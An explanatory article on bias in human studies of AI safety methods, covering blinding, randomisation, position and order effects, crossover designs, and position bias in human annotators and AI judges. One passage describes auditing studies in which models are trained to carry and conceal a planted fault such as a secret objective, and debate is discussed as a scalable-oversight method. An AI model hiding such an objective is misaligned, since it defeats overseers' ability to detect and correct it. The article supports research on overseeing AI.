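# Blinding, order effects and researcher allegiance in human studies of AI safety techniques

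## How safety techniques are tested on people, and where bias can enter

Human studies of AI safety techniques are experiments in which people use or judge the output of a method for understanding or supervising AI systems. The results depend on how good the method is, but can also depend on how the researcher runs the study. Participants may favour whichever option they see first, do better at a task the second time, or give the answers they think the researcher wants. A researcher who invented one of the methods may unintentionally run the study in a way that favours it. Medicine and psychology have standard defences against these influences. One of the best known is blinding, which means keeping someone in a study from knowing which condition (version under comparison) they are dealing with.

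### Why some claims need human tests

Interpretability researchers try to explain why an AI model behaves as it does, often by examining its internal activity. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that splits this activity into many features, each meant to represent one thing, such as a topic or a tone of voice.

In scalable oversight, weaker judges supervise AI systems that know more or can do more than they do. Irving and colleagues proposed one such method, debate, in 2018. As Carro, Mester and colleagues describe it in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which debater is right. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single expert, the consultant, argues for one answer and the judge can question the consultant.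 In the version that Michael and colleagues introduced in 2023, which *Confirmation bias* (2025) summarises, the consultant argues for the correct answer in only half of the cases, so a judge who believes every consultant scores 50%, the same as chance. The judge's accuracy is the average of how often the judge agrees with consultants who are right and how often the judge rejects consultants who are wrong. A judge who agrees with 90% of the consultants who are right and rejects 30% of those who are wrong scores 60%.

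Computers can settle many questions about these techniques, such as how accurately an SAE reconstructs a model's internal activity or how often one debater beats another. They cannot show that a person who reads an explanation understands the model better, or that a tired non-expert will spot the false argument. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that a check that is easy for an algorithm can be hard for a person. Comparing two entries in a schedule is easy, but verifying a long proof in one pass may exceed the reader's attention. They ran simulations with an AI model as the checker, and they caution that these cannot be used to estimate how reliably people would check.

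AI judges are also an uncertain substitute for human judges in studies of debate. Carro and colleagues found that debate made human judges more accurate but mostly brought no comparable gain for weaker AI judges. AI agents are an uncertain substitute for human readers in studies of explanations, too. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents access to three interpretability tools, including SAEs, and none helped them predict a model's behaviour. This result does not show whether human readers would gain more from the tools or be misled more often.

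### Four common tasks

The quickest way to test an explanation on people is to ask them to rate it. They read a description of an SAE feature, or an explanation of a model's decision, and score how understandable it is. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, for instance, Hase and Bansal (2020) asked users to rate how well explanations revealed the reasons for a model's behaviour. A known weakness of ratings is that readers may give a high score to an explanation they find clear or convincing even though it misdescribes the model. Zhang and colleagues stress this distinction between plausible and faithful explanations.

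Prediction tasks avoid part of this problem. In forward simulation, which Doshi-Velez and Kim set out in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), a person receives an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In a counterfactual version, the person predicts what the model would output if the input changed. For example, in a case from Karvonen and colleagues, a model misdescribed the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The proposed explanation was that the parameter names "max" and "min" caused the error. Someone who had read this explanation could have predicted that neutral names would remove the error. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30 responses.

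Prediction tasks can also be flawed, as Hase and Bansal note, because many explanations directly reveal the model's output, which makes predicting it trivial. Successful prediction does not guarantee that people and AI systems will work better together. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) treats successful prediction as a minimal requirement for an explanation.

The third task is to answer a question after reading arguments about it. In Carro and colleagues' single-judge experiments, a judge first chose between two statements on an unfamiliar scientific or technological topic and gave a confidence score from 0 to 100. The judge then read a debate, with three turns of up to 100 words from each side, and answered again. The researchers knew which statement was true, so they could score both answers.

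In an auditing study, researchers train a model to have a fault and to conceal it. The fault might be a secret objective, for example. Auditors then try to find it, and the researchers compare those who have a particular tool with those who don't. Because the researchers planted the fault, they can check whether an auditor has found it. But planted faults are somewhat less realistic, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that a tool's success on them may not carry over to behaviour that arises naturally.

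### Designs, controls and outcomes

In a within-subjects design, every participant goes through every condition, while in a between-subjects design, each participant goes through only one. In *Within-subjects vs. Between-subjects Designs*, MacKenzie generally prefers within-subjects designs where there is a choice. They need fewer participants, and personal differences affect the comparison less because a careful person is careful in every condition. The drawback is that each condition can affect the next. Human judges in Rahman and colleagues' *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) completed an average of 6.6 consultancy tasks and 8.8 debate tasks, enough for learning and fatigue to affect their later judgments. Carro and colleagues showed each participant a single debate to avoid such effects.

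Researchers compare a technique with a control condition, which might be no explanation, an older method, or a placebo version of the interface with the key feature switched off. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) calls for interfaces that are identical apart from what is being tested, since otherwise researchers can mistake the effect of a better layout for the effect of a better method.

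Randomisation means that chance decides which condition each participant gets or, in a within-subjects study, the order of the conditions. It prevents anyone's choices from concentrating skilled or enthusiastic people in one group. The person who enrols participants should also be unable to see the next assignment, which is called allocation concealment. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the commentary on medicine's standard checklist for reporting trials, distinguishes this from blinding, which keeps assignments hidden after people have received them.

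Blinding the scorer matters most when the outcome is subjective, such as a clarity rating or an essay score. Objective outcomes, such as the number of correct predictions, leave the scorer little room for leniency, but they can still be biased. A participant who knows which method the researcher favours can try harder when using it.

### An invented study, from recruitment to analysis

Suppose a researcher has invented a method, ClearPath, that explains in a sentence why a filter blocks or passes a message. To compare it with an older method, which highlights the words that mattered most, she recruits 20 people for a within-subjects study. With each method, every participant predicts the filter's decision on 20 messages, rates the explanations for clarity from 1 to 7, and writes a paragraph on how the filter works. At the end, they see pairs of explanations side by side and pick the better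 one. The researcher runs the sessions, scores the paragraphs and analyses the data herself.

Bias can enter before any participants arrive. The researcher has spent months tuning ClearPath but only an afternoon setting up the highlighting, and she has chosen a filter on which she knows ClearPath does well. This is researcher allegiance, a prior belief in, or stake in, one of the methods being compared, and it doesn't require dishonesty. Her invitation to colleagues reads "help us test our new explanation method". That wording is a demand characteristic, a cue from which participants can infer what she hopes to find, and colleagues have an extra reason to give her that result.

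Next, the researcher must decide which method each participant uses first. If she tosses a coin for each of the 20 participants, the chance of a ten–ten split is only about 18%. A computer can instead shuffle a list containing ten slots for each order and keep it hidden from her while she enrols people.

When a session begins, she explains ClearPath warmly and gives two extra examples. The *Principles and Guidelines* paper lists a nearly identical threat, in which an enthusiastic researcher gives the treatment group richer onboarding. The screens are headed "ClearPath" and "Baseline". If the names alone change how people judge the explanations, that is a label effect.

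Participants then make their predictions, which order effects can bias. An order effect is a change in a response caused by what the person saw or did earlier in the session. If the two methods are equally good but practice adds two correct answers in the second block, ClearPath will appear better by two when everyone uses highlighting first. Counterbalancing gives half the participants the reverse order. ClearPath then leads by two in one group and trails by two in the other, so the average difference is zero.

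That cancellation works only if practice helps equally in both orders. ClearPath's sentences might teach people the filter's rules, so that those who start with ClearPath gain four answers in the later highlighting block, while those who start with highlighting still gain two. The average is then (2 − 4) / 2 = −1, and ClearPath looks worse than the older method because it taught people more. This is carry-over, the part of an order effect that depends on which condition came before. MacKenzie advises a between-subjects design when a researcher suspects it.

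In the side-by-side comparison, her software always puts ClearPath on the left. Some people tend to choose an option because of its position, and this position bias counts for or against ClearPath in every pair. Swapping the sides at random would spread the bias over both methods. She also sits in the room while participants give their ratings, and they may be reluctant to tell her that the method she invented is confusing.

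Afterwards she becomes the rater, the person who scores outputs or outcomes. She knows which paragraphs followed ClearPath, and in one of them she takes a vague sentence as a sign of understanding, though she would mark it down elsewhere. In the analysis, two participants have odd results, and leaving them out helps ClearPath. She also has four outcomes to choose from, and she presents the clarity ratings as the main result because only they strongly favour her method. Preregistration, a public and dated record of the hypotheses and analyses made before the data exist, would make both decisions visible. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, for example, the preregistered primary outcome was the share of 20 test decisions that each participant predicted correctly.

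### Random error and systematic bias

The obvious complaint about this study is that 20 people are too few. That is a complaint about random error, the luck of who happened to take part and how they felt that day. Higgins, Altman and Sterne (2017), in *Assessing risk of bias in included studies*, separate it from bias by imagining that researchers repeat the same study many times. With random error alone, the results scatter but are right on average. With bias they are wrong on average. In symbols:

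observed difference = true difference + bias + random error

Adding participants reduces the typical size of the random error, in proportion to one over the square root of their number, but does not change the bias.

Suppose the two methods are equally clear, but labels and politeness add half a point to ClearPath's clarity ratings, and the difference between a person's two ratings has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With 20 participants, a typical result is a lead of 0.5 with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 1.2. The interval includes zero, so a sensible reader would draw no conclusion. With 500 participants, the interval runs from about 0.37 to 0.63, and the study wrongly appears to prove that ClearPath is clearer. Pooling many such studies has the same effect, which Higgins and colleagues describe as a narrow confidence interval around the wrong estimate.

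The same flaw may inflate an effect in one study and shrink it in another. In the ClearPath study, for example, carry-over worked against ClearPath's inventor. A missing control shows a risk of bias, but the size of that bias is usually unknown, so a reader cannot correct for it by subtracting a standard amount from the result.

### Who can be blinded

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls for studies to report blinding separately for participants, the experimenters who run the sessions, raters and analysts, and to state plainly where blinding is impossible. The term "double blind" is too vague for this. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* cites a survey of 200 "double blind" trials in which the trials' authors reported 18 different combinations of blinded groups.

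Analysts are the easiest to blind, since a colleague can replace the condition names with codes until the analysis is final. Raters are the next easiest, because someone outside the project can score the paragraphs in random order with names and other identifying details removed, although the text may still reveal the method if participants repeat its vocabulary. An experimenter who talks to participants is harder to blind because she will often see their screens, but she can hand the sessions to an assistant who does not know which method is hers, or to software with fixed instructions.

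Participants are the hardest people to blind because they can see the technique they are using. An auditor knows whether she has a tool, and a judge knows whether there are two debaters or one consultant. Readers of explanations can see that one method writes sentences and the other highlights words, though they need not know which is new. In debate studies, researchers can still hide from judges which debater is right and which format the researchers expect to win. In a between-subjects study, they can also avoid mentioning that other judges are seeing a different format, so that a judge who sees two debaters has no reason to think debate is the condition being tested.

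## Position bias when two options are compared side by side

The software in the ClearPath study always put ClearPath on the left, so participants who didn't know which of the two explanations was new could still have been influenced by its position. Position bias can arise whenever people choose between two things on one page, such as two debaters' answers or the pairs of chatbot responses that annotators compare to produce training data for AI models. Annotation projects are a good place to look for the bias because they contain thousands of comparisons.

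### An accidental finding about stockings

In 1977, Nisbett and Wilson described a large position effect they had found by accident. They had asked passers-by in shops to judge the quality of clothing in a supposed consumer survey, and had tried without success to manipulate how the garments smelled. In one study, 378 people judged four different nightgowns. In the other, 52 people judged four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Both groups chose the right-most item disproportionately often, and the stocking group preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one.

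Nobody mentioned position when the interviewers asked for reasons, and almost everyone denied that it might have mattered when asked directly. Researchers therefore can't detect this bias by asking raters about it afterwards, and have to compare how often raters choose the option in each position.

Nisbett and Wilson were unsure of the cause, but suggested that people might be following a shopper's habit of looking along the whole display before choosing, which would favour whatever they saw last. If so, the order in which people read the options matters more than which one is on the right. The effect is unlikely to be as large in safety studies, because two explanations usually differ in ways a reader can notice, whereas the stockings differed only in position.

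### Adding place to a model of comparisons

Statisticians often analyse paired choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each option i a strength, θᵢ, and assumes that

log-odds that i beats j = θᵢ − θⱼ

The odds are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. An even contest has log-odds of 0, and a 60% chance of winning has log-odds of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

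Davidson and Beaver added a term for order in 1977:

log-odds that i beats j = θᵢ − θⱼ + δ

Here δ is the advantage of i's place. It is positive when i has the favoured place and negative, by the same amount, when j has it. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, applies the model to chess, where playing white is the favoured place. (Glickman's α is twice this δ, because it measures how much the log-odds change when the players swap colours.)

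Adding δ to the log-odds multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, e^δ. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) describes this multiplicative form as preferable because the order effect does not depend on how strong the competitors are. In percentage points, though, the effect is largest in close contests. A δ of 0.5 raises a 50% chance to 62%, but a 95% chance only to 97%. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports this pattern in an AI judge, GPT-4. Its position bias was more noticeable when the two models it compared were close in performance and could almost disappear when they were far apart. Studies that compare a new safety method with a slightly older one are more likely to involve close contests.

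### How large the bias is in people

The best-known figure for position bias in human annotators comes from *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), a dataset built at Nvidia. Three to five annotators compared the two responses in each task. They could call one response slightly better, better or much better, or reject both, but could not call them equal. The researchers averaged the three most similar verdicts and rounded the result. Response 2 won 41.6% of the tasks and Response 1 won 36.5%, a gap of 5.1 points. In the remaining 22% or so, the average rounded to a tie.

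Chance is a poor explanation for that gap, which, with about 9,100 tasks, is more than five standard errors from zero if the tasks are independent. Most of the gap, 3.7 points, came from tasks where the winner was only slightly better, as expected if position matters most in close contests.

Annotators may have preferred Response 2 because it was better, rather than because of its position. Wang and colleagues point out that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Alternatively, they suggest a recency effect, in which the response people read last makes a stronger impression. Individual helpfulness scores show a similar gap, with Response 2 scoring higher in 39.3% of tasks and Response 1 in 33.9%. That fits the idea that the second responses were better, but annotators could see both responses when they scored them, so recency could have raised Response 2's scores too.

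The successor dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), shows almost no overall lean towards either position. Its 40,476 comparisons were scored from −3, a strong preference for Response 1, to +3, a strong preference for Response 2. The mean was −0.003, compared with 0.065 in the earlier dataset, but the direction differed by task. On programming tasks the mean was −0.128, towards Response 1, while on general, scientific and multilingual tasks it was between 0.023 and 0.042, towards Response 2. The programming mean is about six standard errors from zero. Uneven placement of the models could again explain it, as the researchers acknowledge, and so could a real difference in how people read code.

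Showing people the same pair of answers in both orders ensures that each model appears equally often in each position. Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) did this in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, with 75 crowd workers in 25 groups of three. The workers in each group each judged 15 pairs of answers to one question, then the same pairs in reverse order. The interface told them to open System A's answer before System B's, so the effects of position and reading order can't be separated. On average, workers chose the same position both times in 20% of pairs. The figure for Vicuna, an AI model of the time, was 32%, and the researchers conclude that people are less biased than AI judges on average.

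The 20% is hard to interpret. It counts only the more common of the two directions (first place both times, or last place both times), so the total is somewhere between 20% and 40%. People can also choose the same place twice without position bias, because they are inconsistent. Someone who tosses a coin for every choice will pick the first place both times in 25% of pairs. A rater with no position bias who picks her favoured answer 72% of the time will pick the first place both times in 0.72 × 0.28, or about 20%, of pairs. She is equally likely to pick the last place both times, so the difference between the two rates measures the bias. Koo and colleagues give both rates for AI judges (17% and 6% for GPT-4, for example) but only the larger one for people.

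An average position bias can also come from a few careless raters. *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators* (2016) describes a method for finding crowd workers who favour one side. In an image-comparison task, one worker chose the left-hand image 96 times and the right-hand one never, and another worker's split was 90 to 0. In a task where 346 workers judged which of two texts was harder to read, the method flagged only six, four of whom leaned left and two right. If one rater in 20 always chooses the second option and the other 19 have no lean, the second option wins 52.5% of choices and the first 47.5%, a gap of 5 points. Careless raters are a less likely explanation in HelpSteer2-Preference, because its filtering discarded the verdicts that differed most from the rest. A small crowdsourced study without such a filter would be more vulnerable to their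 effect.

In other human studies, the effect of position can't be separated from that of another factor. In *PerSo* (2026), a study of how well models and people judge persuasion, the correct answer was in second place in most of the items shown to human annotators, so anyone who answered well would seem to favour second place. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), people judged debates about four detective stories. The side that accused the true culprit always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two, which makes it impossible to separate any advantage of speaking first from differences between the stories.

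These results differ in both the direction and the size of the position bias they find. The preference for one position in carefully filtered annotation data is small, and none of the human figures above cleanly separates the effect of position from the quality of the options or from raters' inconsistency. A researcher who has always put her method in the same position therefore can't correct her results by subtracting a known bias.

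### What a small bias does to 2,000 judgments

Suppose that ClearPath and the highlighting method are equally good, that 100 people each compare 20 pairs of explanations, and that the whole HelpSteer2 gap of 5.1 points is position bias. If each tie counts as half a win for either side, the favoured place wins 52.55% of the time and the other place 47.45%. The strengths cancel, which leaves

δ = ln(52.55/47.45) ≈ 0.10

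If the software always gives ClearPath the favoured place, ClearPath should win about 1,051 of the 2,000 judgments. The standard error of the count in an even contest is √(2,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 22.4, so the expected result is 2.3 standard errors from even. ClearPath needs at least 1,044 wins for a statistically significant lead in a conventional test at the 5% level. It would reach that number in roughly 63% of such studies, although the two methods are equally good. With 200 judgments, the expected lead would be only 0.7 standard errors, which most researchers would rightly dismiss.

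Excluding ties changes the numbers. The favoured position then wins 53.3% of the time, δ is about 0.13, and ClearPath's expected total is 1,065 wins, which is 2.9 standard errors from an even split.

Both calculations treat the 2,000 judgments as independent, but 20 judgments by one person are usually more alike than 20 by different people. *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data* (Agresti, 1992) shows how to allow for this dependence when the same raters compare every pair of treatments. If the correlation between any two choices by the same rater is 0.05, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, and a lead of 51 wins is only 1.6 standard errors from even. Allowing for the dependence would therefore make a false claim less likely, but it would not remove the 51 extra wins that position bias gave ClearPath.

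Fixed placement can also hide a real improvement. If ClearPath would win 52.55% of choices in a fair comparison but always appears in the worse position, the expected result is a draw.

### Random placement and exact balance

The simplest remedy is to randomize the positions of the two methods separately for each pair, so that equally good methods have the same expected win rate.

When one method is better, random placement makes its advantage look slightly smaller. Suppose ClearPath would win 70% of choices if place had no effect. With a δ of 0.10, it wins 72.1% in the favoured place and 67.9% in the other, for an average just under 70%. The drop is noticeable only when the bias is strong. With a δ of 1, ClearPath wins 86% in the favoured place but 46% in the other, for an average of 66%. The average falls because the favoured place adds less to the win rate of a method that is already ahead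 than the other place takes away.

Researchers need to shuffle the two responses before anyone judges them. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, report that humans preferred the second response almost exactly half the time. This does not show that people have no position bias, because the human votes came from three existing datasets and the researchers randomly assigned the responses to positions A and B after people had voted. That produces an even split however biased the voters were, and any effect of the original order remains in the votes.

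One method can also get the favoured place more often by chance. In 2,000 judgments, it will typically get that place about 22 times more or fewer than the expected 1,000. This hardly matters when the bias is weak, since it changes the method's expected total by about one win when δ is 0.10, but by about ten when δ is 1. Exact balance, in which each method has each place in half the pairs, removes this source of error and takes little effort. It works best within each rater and each type of task, because some raters always click on one side and others may lean one way on code and another on prose. Balance across the whole study could still leave ClearPath on the left for most of the raters who always click left.

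### Showing each pair both ways

A stricter approach is to show every pair twice, with the positions swapped, and count a win only when the same option wins both times. This shows which choices depended on position, but it doubles the work, so 2,000 judgments cover only 1,000 pairs.

Raters who see a pair again in reverse order may remember it. *FiRE* (2026), which presents a method for ranking machine translations, tested AI judges for position bias but did not test its human annotators in detail because they might recall the sentences or their earlier judgments. A rater who remembers choosing the shorter translation may choose it again to be consistent, which would make position bias look smaller than it is. Koo and colleagues' workers, who saw 15 pairs and their reversals in one task, may have done the same. Learning and fatigue over a session can also change the second answer.

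Giving the reversed pair to a different person avoids the memory problem. When the two people disagree, the researcher can no longer tell whether the cause is position bias or a difference in preference. Across many pairs, though, the two orders still balance, and the difference between their results still shows the average position bias.

### Estimating the bias

A researcher who has recorded the placements can also use standard software to estimate δ along with the strengths. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025) documents a package that can include an order effect, also called a "home advantage". Suppose a study compares two methods, and ClearPath wins 60% of choices in the favoured place (log-odds 0.41) and 55% in the other (0.20). ClearPath's true advantage is half the sum, 0.30, which corresponds to a win rate of about 57.5%, and δ is half the difference, 0.10. If the model is right, the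 estimated advantage, unlike a simple average of win rates, does not shrink when the bias is strong.

The method fails if ClearPath always appears in the same position, because the data can then only be used to estimate the sum of its advantage and δ. A log-odds of 0.10 could mean that ClearPath is better and there is no position bias, or that the two options are equally good and δ is 0.10. Collecting more judgments with the same placement won't distinguish between these explanations.

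Even with varied placement, the usual model assumes a single δ for every pair. Glickman proposes a model for chess in which the advantage of playing white can grow with the average strength of the two players, since stronger players may make better use of it. His evidence from master games was not conclusive. In studies of AI output, the opposite leans in HelpSteer3-Preference are a reason to estimate δ separately for code and other tasks, unless uneven placement of the models caused them. A small study may not have enough data to estimate each δ.

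Ties and graded answers need models that allow more than two outcomes. Glickman's model, like several older ones, includes a separate probability of a tie. Agresti's models use a seven-step scale from strong preference for one option, through no preference, to strong preference for the other. This scale keeps information that a researcher would lose by reducing each answer to a win or a loss.

### Position bias in AI judges

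AI models, which increasingly do the rating that people used to do, also show position bias. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four AI judges on 1,200 pairs each, in both orders. When the judges had to pick a winner, they chose the same position both times in 24% (GPT-OSS-120b) to 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1) of pairs. Choosing at random would give 50%. Koo and colleagues' human total, between 20% and 40%, overlaps with this range, although the tasks were different.

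The direction of position bias depends on the judge. In *EduBench* (2025), GPT-4o chose the first answer three to seven times as often as the second, even after the researchers reversed the order. In *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026), the first answer won on 21 of 29 questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge but on only 17 with GPT-4.1-mini, a result that chance could easily produce. Other models prefer the second answer. Wedgwood and colleagues randomly ordered the two responses in each of the 27,734 pairs they showed to AI judges, so their AI figures measure position bias, although their human figure does not. GPT-5.1 chose the second response 53.1% of the time, Gemini 3 Flash 52.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 61.2%. In PerSo, 12 of 15 models chose the first option between 45% and 58% of the time, and the other three chose the second 60% to 65.5% of the time.

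Human annotators, like AI judges, may have position bias. In HelpSteer2, they preferred the second response 53.3% of the time, excluding ties. If position bias explains the whole gap between the two positions, their bias toward the second response is slightly above that of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash and far below that of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models have since replaced all three, and because the bias varies so much between models, researchers have to measure it again for each new judge.

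Position bias can also distort a judge's apparent accuracy. If a judge leans towards the second answer, a test that always puts the right answer second will overstate the judge's accuracy. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) therefore measured how often AI judges agreed with human preferences when the answer people preferred came first and when it came second, then averaged the two results.

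It is much easier to show each pair in both orders to an AI judge than to a person, because the AI can make each judgment with no memory of the last. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, showed the judge every pair in both orders and averaged the results. They found position bias especially common in smaller models. Averaging can't recover a real preference if the model's verdict depended only on the order. In *LCES* (2025), a study of automated essay scoring, Mistral-7B changed its verdict on 51.4% of pairs from one set of essays when the order changed. Correcting for position raised its agreement with human scores only from 0.510 to 0.536, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

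Letting the judge declare a tie can make the bias seem to disappear. When Koo and colleagues added that option, Vicuna's rate of choosing the same position in both orders fell from 32% to zero, because it declared a tie 99% of the time. The researchers who tested the four judges of summaries therefore count separately the pairs in which the same option wins in both orders, the verdict flips, both orders end in a tie, or only one order does. A low rate of flips is a good sign only if the judge also picks the same winner in both orders for a large share of pairs.

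## Order effects across trials and turns

Participants who make 40 predictions or judge eight debates change as they go, so the order in which they use the methods can affect the results. Randomising which method appears on the left does not control for this order.

### Four causes

Learning usually raises later scores, as practice did in the ClearPath study, while fatigue usually lowers them. Fatigue may matter less than researchers fear, at least in questionnaires. *Survey item placement has little effect on data quality or treatment-effect estimates* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on five surveys with 15,159 respondents in total. The finding may not carry over to judging technical arguments or searching a model for a hidden fault, which are much harder work.

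First impressions can anchor later judgments. A participant who sees five wrong explanations first may distrust the next 35, even if they are all correct. Counterbalancing the methods doesn't prevent this, because the effect depends on which items come early. Researchers can give each participant a different random order of items, so that one misleading set of early items doesn't affect everyone.

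The fourth cause, carry-over, often results from the other three, when one method teaches people more than the other, tires them more or leaves a worse impression.

### The two-period crossover

Medical researchers call a counterbalanced study of two methods, A and B, a crossover trial. Let d be the true advantage of A, and let p be the change from the first block to the second that everyone shares, such as the gain from practice. Let c_A be the additional change in the second block for people who used A first, and c_B the same for people who used B first. Each person's score with A minus their score with B is then, on average:

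A first: d − p − c_A

B first: d + p + c_B

The average of the two groups is

estimate = d − (c_A − c_B)/2

The shared change p cancels out, but half the difference in carry-over remains. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, prove an equivalent result that holds even when the effects vary from person to person. The estimate is correct if average carry-over is equal in the two groups, even if it isn't zero.

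Suppose a new explanation method adds 5 points to a prediction score, and practice adds 8 points in the second block. If everyone uses the new method second, it appears to add 13. With counterbalancing, half the participants use it second and show an advantage of 13, and the other half use it first and show 5 − 8 = −3. The average is 5, which is the method's actual effect.

Now suppose that the new method also teaches people how the model works, so that those who start with it gain 12 points in the second block instead of 8. Their group shows 5 − 12 = −7, and the average falls to 3. The 4-point difference in carry-over causes a 2-point error. If the new method instead exhausted people, so that they gained only 4 points, the average would be 7.

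The two groups must also have equal weight in the average. Suppose 12 people use the old method first and eight use the new one first. Averaging all 20 individual differences gives (12 × 13 − 8 × 3)/20 = 6.6 in the example without carry-over, because the average still includes part of the practice gain. Averaging within each group first, then across the two, gives the correct 5. Liu and Zhang recommend a regression that does the same thing. It estimates the difference between methods separately in each block and accounts for each person contributing two scores.

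### Why a test for carry-over doesn't solve the problem

Many researchers first test for unequal carry-over. If they find none, they use both blocks. Otherwise, they use only the first, which earlier conditions can't have affected. Penn State's *Disadvantages*, part of a course on crossover designs, warns that this procedure produces too many false positives.

One problem is that the test is weak. Liu and Zhang illustrate this with a survey experiment in which 453 people said how much they supported government spending on "welfare" and on "assistance to the poor", in one order or the other. A study of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a wording effect of 0.20 points on the three-point scale from the first answers alone, but a difference in carry-over would have to be 0.34 points to have the same chance of being detected. Smaller differences often go unnoticed and bias the result. In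 calculations based on this survey, the procedure's supposed 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect 92.4% of the time when carry-over was equal, but only 43.3% of the time when it differed by 0.19 points.

Liu and Zhang suggest that researchers report how large the difference in carry-over would have to be to make a significant result non-significant. As a multiple of the estimated effect, that threshold is

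2 × (1 − 1.96/t)

where t is the estimate divided by its standard error. If t is 6, the difference in carry-over would have to be 1.35 times the estimated effect. If t is 2.5, a difference of 0.43 times the effect is enough. Across eight papers with significant results, the estimated difference averaged 0.35 times the effect, compared with an average threshold of 1.17. Most of those results therefore look safe, but a barely significant one would not be.

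Larger experiments also suggest that the bias in surveys is modest. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2026), in *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*, ran six classic political science experiments with 13,163 American adults and varied whether people answered once or more than once. Repeated measurement consistently made the effects look smaller, by roughly 20% according to Liu and Zhang's summary. Jordan and colleagues still recommend it for many purposes because it greatly improves precision. Carry-over could be much larger in interpretability studies, because users should learn something about the model from an explanation method that works well, whereas survey respondents learn little from reading a differently worded question.

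### Latin squares and Williams designs

Four conditions can appear in 24 different orders, too many for a small study to use equally. A Latin square reduces these to four, in which each condition appears once in every position. A Williams design is a Latin square that also balances which condition comes immediately before which. Penn State's *Definitions with a Crossover Design* gives an example of each:

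| Group | Simple Latin square | Williams design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A B C D | A B C D |
| 2 | B C D A | B D A C |
| 3 | C D A B | C A D B |
| 4 | D A B C | D C B A |

Both squares cancel the shared effects of practice and fatigue. In the simple square, however, B comes immediately after A in three of the four groups, while C and D never do. If all four conditions are equally good but A adds 4 points to whatever comes next, B's average rises by 3 points and B wrongly looks best. In the Williams design, B, C and D each follow A once, so their averages all rise by 1 point. Comparisons among those three are fair, but A looks 1 point worse than they do.

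Balance therefore reduces the error without removing it. Penn State's *Higher-order Carryover Effects* explains that the averages are free of carry-over only if all conditions produce the same amount. Repeating the last block, as in A B C D D, makes each condition follow every condition, including itself, equally often. This cancels carry-over that lasts one block, but it makes the session longer. It does not cancel the effect of a lesson that people remember until the end. In the Williams design, such a lesson would make A look 2 points worse instead of 1.

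An even number of conditions needs only one such square, but an odd number needs two. Five conditions require ten orders, so the number of participants should be a multiple of ten.

### When to use separate groups

In a drug trial, researchers can wait between treatments until the first drug has left the body. Penn State notes that waiting helps less when the first treatment has changed people permanently, as when they learn something from an educational test. An auditor who has found a model's planted fault can't search for it again with a different tool. Giving her a second model with a different fault avoids that problem, but she may still use search strategies she learned with the first tool.

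A between-subjects design is better when a method is likely to teach people something lasting, or when seeing both methods would reveal which one the researcher is testing. But it gives less precise estimates with the same number of participants. In the welfare survey, the standard error was 0.033 using both answers and 0.070 using the first answers alone. A between-subjects study would need more than four times as many participants to reach 0.033.

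Ho and Min (2025), in *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs*, advise against using these designs to estimate average effects, because researchers usually can't verify beforehand that carry-over will be equal. They accept that the designs may be necessary when participants are scarce or expensive. Liu and Zhang are more favourable, because the first block is already a between-subjects experiment. Adding a second block requires few extra resources, and researchers can still fall back on the first. This works only if participants don't learn about the second method before they finish the first block.

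Ho and Min's caution seems right for a method meant to teach people how a model behaves, and the main result should come from the first block. When a dozen specialists are rating clarity, a crossover is the better choice because a between-subjects comparison would be too imprecise to be useful.

### Early successes and failures

Even when each participant uses only one method, the order of the items can matter. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI*, using a tool that searched cooking videos for actions and objects. Students used it to check whether kitchen staff had followed nine rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. Four rules involved things the tool recognised well, four involved things it often got wrong, and the ninth was an attention check. The researchers randomly assigned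 students to see the tool's strengths or its weaknesses first, and to use it with or without explanations of its answers.

Among the 110 students in the analysis, those who saw the tool's weaknesses first made significantly fewer mistakes about the rules. They also underestimated how well the tool recognised what it was good at. Each of these order effects accounted for about 6% of the variation between students, after setting aside the effects of explanations. Explanations did not reduce mistakes. Nourani and colleagues conclude that a good first impression led people to rely too much on the tool, while a bad one made them rely more on themselves.

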